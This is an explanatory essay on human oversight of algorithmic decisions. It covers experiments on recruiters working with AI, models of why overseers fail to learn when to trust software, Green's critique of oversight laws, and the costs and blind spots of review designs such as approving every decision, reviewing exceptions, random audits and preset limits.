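Those experiments mostly tested older AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a measure of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. This shortfall looks larger than in the earlier analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have changed.

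AI agents did nearly all the work for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The studies also varied widely, so the average is of little use for predicting results at a particular firm. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways too.

The averages could also understate what a reviewer adds in a business. A shop manager who knows about a street fair has information the software lacks, and a risk officer may justify her salary by preventing one disaster in ten years. An experiment that scores everyone on the same ordinary cases would measure neither benefit.

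### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people pay less attention when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he could check the recruiters' answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters different AIs or none, and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. The results cover each recruiter's last 32 applications.

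| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 |

The recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and followed its advice more often. But the experiment is weak evidence that a worse AI leads to better decisions, because the one-point difference in accuracy between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The group with the weaker AI did better by a clearer margin on a second measure, which also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but that result was only borderline statistically significant.

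Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have affected them as much as the percentages did. He is more confident about the results on time and effort.

Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have done better by accepting all its advice. They got about 11 fewer right answers per 100 applications than the AI alone. Even recruiters who had read that their AI was almost always right reached only 85%. The recruiters' main problem was therefore that they overrode good advice too often, rather than the inattention suggested by the paper's title.

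Dell'Acqua's model shows how a better AI could do harm. Suppose a recruiter who reads an application carefully is always right, but she makes the effort only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. If the AI is 80% sure, she reads the application and gets it right. If a better AI is 92% sure, she accepts its answer and is wrong 8% of the time. This result depends on careful reading never failing. The recruiters who had no AI were right only 72% of the time, so the better AI's answer was more accurate than their own judgment.

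### Why an overseer may never learn which is better

A reviewer could learn from experience when to trust the software, but only if she finds out whether it was right. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model a person who supervises a machine through a series of important decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She learns whether the machine was right only if she orders the biopsy; otherwise, her opinion of the machine stays the same.

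An insurance investigator has the same problem. Suppose software flags 100 claims as fraudulent, and 60 of them are. She investigates 60 of the flagged claims and finds 36 frauds. The other 40 look honest to her, so she pays them, but 24 of those are fraudulent. The rate of fraud is 60% in both groups, so she did no better than if she had picked claims at random. But she sees only that the software was wrong about 24 of the claims she investigated, which seems to justify her doubts.

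In the model, such a person may hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. She may also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) explains that her overrides need not come from any inherent distrust of machines, though an observer might take them for algorithm aversion.

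The investigator could test her judgment by checking ten of the 40 claims at random. About six would turn out to be fraudulent, which should make her doubt it. The person in the model doesn't experiment like this because the stakes are so high that she concentrates on making the best choice in each case. A firm can take a longer view and pay for the ten investigations. The same test costs a lender more, because it has to make some loans it expects to lose money on.

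Reviewers may also lose the chance to improve their judgment. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) argues that people can sensibly copy an assistant that has always been right, and check more after they have seen it make mistakes. People may therefore learn less from an assistant that never errs, even if it explains every answer correctly. This is a theory rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that a reviewer who has spent years approving good decisions may be badly prepared when the software fails.

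### How oversight rules can protect a bad system

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict only decisions made without any human involvement. Others require that a person be able to override the algorithm, and the strictest ones require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. He argues that under all three approaches, people can't reliably do the job the rules give them, and the rules make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use.

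One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin case about a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. There is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and if the score can change sentences, the judge's discretion doesn't resolve the court's concerns about errors and bias.

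Oversight can also move blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. The chief said that facial recognition hadn't failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had put the system into use.

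The officers were in Elish's moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely controlled. The same could happen to a bank employee who approves 240 automated loans a day. When one goes badly wrong, the log records her name beside the approval, but not who gave her two minutes per loan or who bought the software. The bank can then discipline her without changing anything else.

Green proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan. He would let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions that need little discretion, and keep people in charge of those that need a lot.

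His evidence comes largely from courts and police forces, and a firm has no voters to consult about its ordering software. But a firm could still test whether human oversight helps before relying on it, as he proposes. A lender, for example, could give its reviewers 200 old cases with known outcomes and see whether they improve on the software's decisions.

### Appeals, legitimacy and learning

Defenders of human review can reply that accuracy isn't its only purpose, because people who receive a bad decision need someone to appeal to. Appeals may also find mistakes more efficiently than routine approval, because the applicant supplies new information. The nurse whose income was wrong, for example, can send in her payslip. If 1% of all refusals are mistakes but 10% of the appealed ones are, a reviewer who handles appeals will see ten times as many mistakes per case as one who checks every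 refusal. But many mistakes are never appealed, and Green points out that the harm may be done before an appeal succeeds.

Human review can also make a decision more legitimate. Green cites research in which people saw algorithms' decisions as less fair than human ones and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. He accepts that justice sometimes requires human judgment about a person's circumstances. A worker facing dismissal may reasonably want to explain herself to someone, even if a formula predicts performance better. This argument holds only if the reviewer listens and can change the result. If the reviewer can't change it, the worker has been misled about who made the decision.

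Reviewers can also help a firm improve its software. A warehouse supervisor who spots an outdated picking rate can get it corrected for everyone, which is far more useful than cancelling one warning. But this requires the firm to record why reviewers disagree with the software and have someone read the reasons.

### The cost of reviewing 10,000 decisions a day

If a firm makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each, the reviews take 333 hours a day, which would occupy about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. At €30 an hour, the reviews cost €10,000 a day, or €1 per decision.

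Suppose 100 of the decisions each day are wrong and the reviewers catch half of them, at a cost to the firm of €200 per mistake caught. If better software makes only ten mistakes a day and the reviewers still catch half, each mistake caught costs €2,000. A reviewer handling 240 cases a day would then come across a mistake only about once every four days, which makes it hard to stay alert.

The reviewers will also change some decisions that were right. If they do this in just 1% of the 9,900 correct cases, they introduce 99 mistakes while fixing 50, so the firm spends €10,000 on review and ends up with 149 mistakes instead of 100. With these figures, review reduces the number of mistakes only if the reviewers wrongly change fewer than about 0.5% of the correct decisions. As software improves, reviewers have fewer mistakes to fix and more correct decisions that they might wrongly change.

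### Four ways to oversee the same decisions

A firm could instead have people review only exceptions, audit a random sample or set limits in advance. In the table, reviewers spend two minutes on each case if they have to approve every one, and ten minutes if they see only exceptions or a sample.

| Design | Staff time per day | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
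| Approve all 10,000 cases | 333 hours | Visible mistakes in any case, before they take effect | Mistakes that take longer than two minutes to find; patterns spread across many reviewers |
| Review the 500 cases the software is least sure about | 83 hours | Hard or unusual cases, before they take effect | Mistakes the software makes confidently |
| Audit 200 random cases | 33 hours | Common faults, including confident mistakes | Most individual mistakes; rare faults |
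| Set limits in advance | Little, apart from blocked cases | Very large decisions and runaway totals | Mistakes inside the limits |

A firm can end up with fewer mistakes when people review only the exceptions than when they must approve every decision. Suppose the 500 uncertain cases contain 40 of the day's 100 mistakes, and reviewers with ten minutes per case catch 32 of them. If they also wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions they see, they add about five mistakes, which leaves 73 in total, compared with 149 when people must approve every decision. If reviewers never changed a correct decision, approving every decision would leave 50 mistakes and reviewing exceptions would leave 68. The two designs leave the same number of mistakes when reviewers wrongly change about one in 500 correct decisions.

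The weakness of reviewing exceptions is that the software helps choose them. It wouldn't flag the shop's order for the week of the street fair, for example. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* advises firms not to judge how far to trust an AI by its reported confidence, and to rely mainly on evidence from outside the system. A firm could also choose exceptions by other criteria, such as a customer complaint or an order far from last year's.

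A random audit is good at detecting a fault that affects many cases, because it selects cases regardless of the software's confidence. With a normal error rate of 1%, a daily sample of 200 contains two mistakes on average. If a fault raises the rate to 5%, the average rises to ten. If the auditors recognise every mistake in the sample, an alarm set at six mistakes would go off on about 94% of days with the fault and on fewer than 2% of normal days.

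The audit does little for most of the people affected, because it covers only 2% of cases, usually after the decisions have taken effect. It can also miss faults that affect few people. If a fault affects 20 applicants a day, there is a two-in-three chance that none of them will be in that day's sample.

Limits are easy to apply and work before any harm is done, which is why trading firms depend on them. But they only stop decisions that are extreme in a way the firm anticipated. A ceiling of 160 cartons would block an order for 1,300, but not the order for 130 that leaves the shelf empty during the fair.

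The designs miss different mistakes, so a firm can combine them. Reviewing 500 exceptions and auditing 200 random cases would take 117 hours a day, or about 15 people instead of 42, even with five times as long for each case. The audit should include both decisions that reviewers changed and those they left alone. When the firm can find out which choice was right, it gets the evidence that the insurance investigator lacked and can send fewer cases to reviewers who make decisions worse.

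The firm can also change the software's authority as this evidence comes in. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* compared such a policy with five simpler ones in simulations. The adaptive policy did best when the AI was good, improving or fragile, but when the AI was consistently poor, a simple policy that quickly fell back on the firm's established method did best. The paper also replayed past market data, but it didn't test the policy on people reviewing real decisions.
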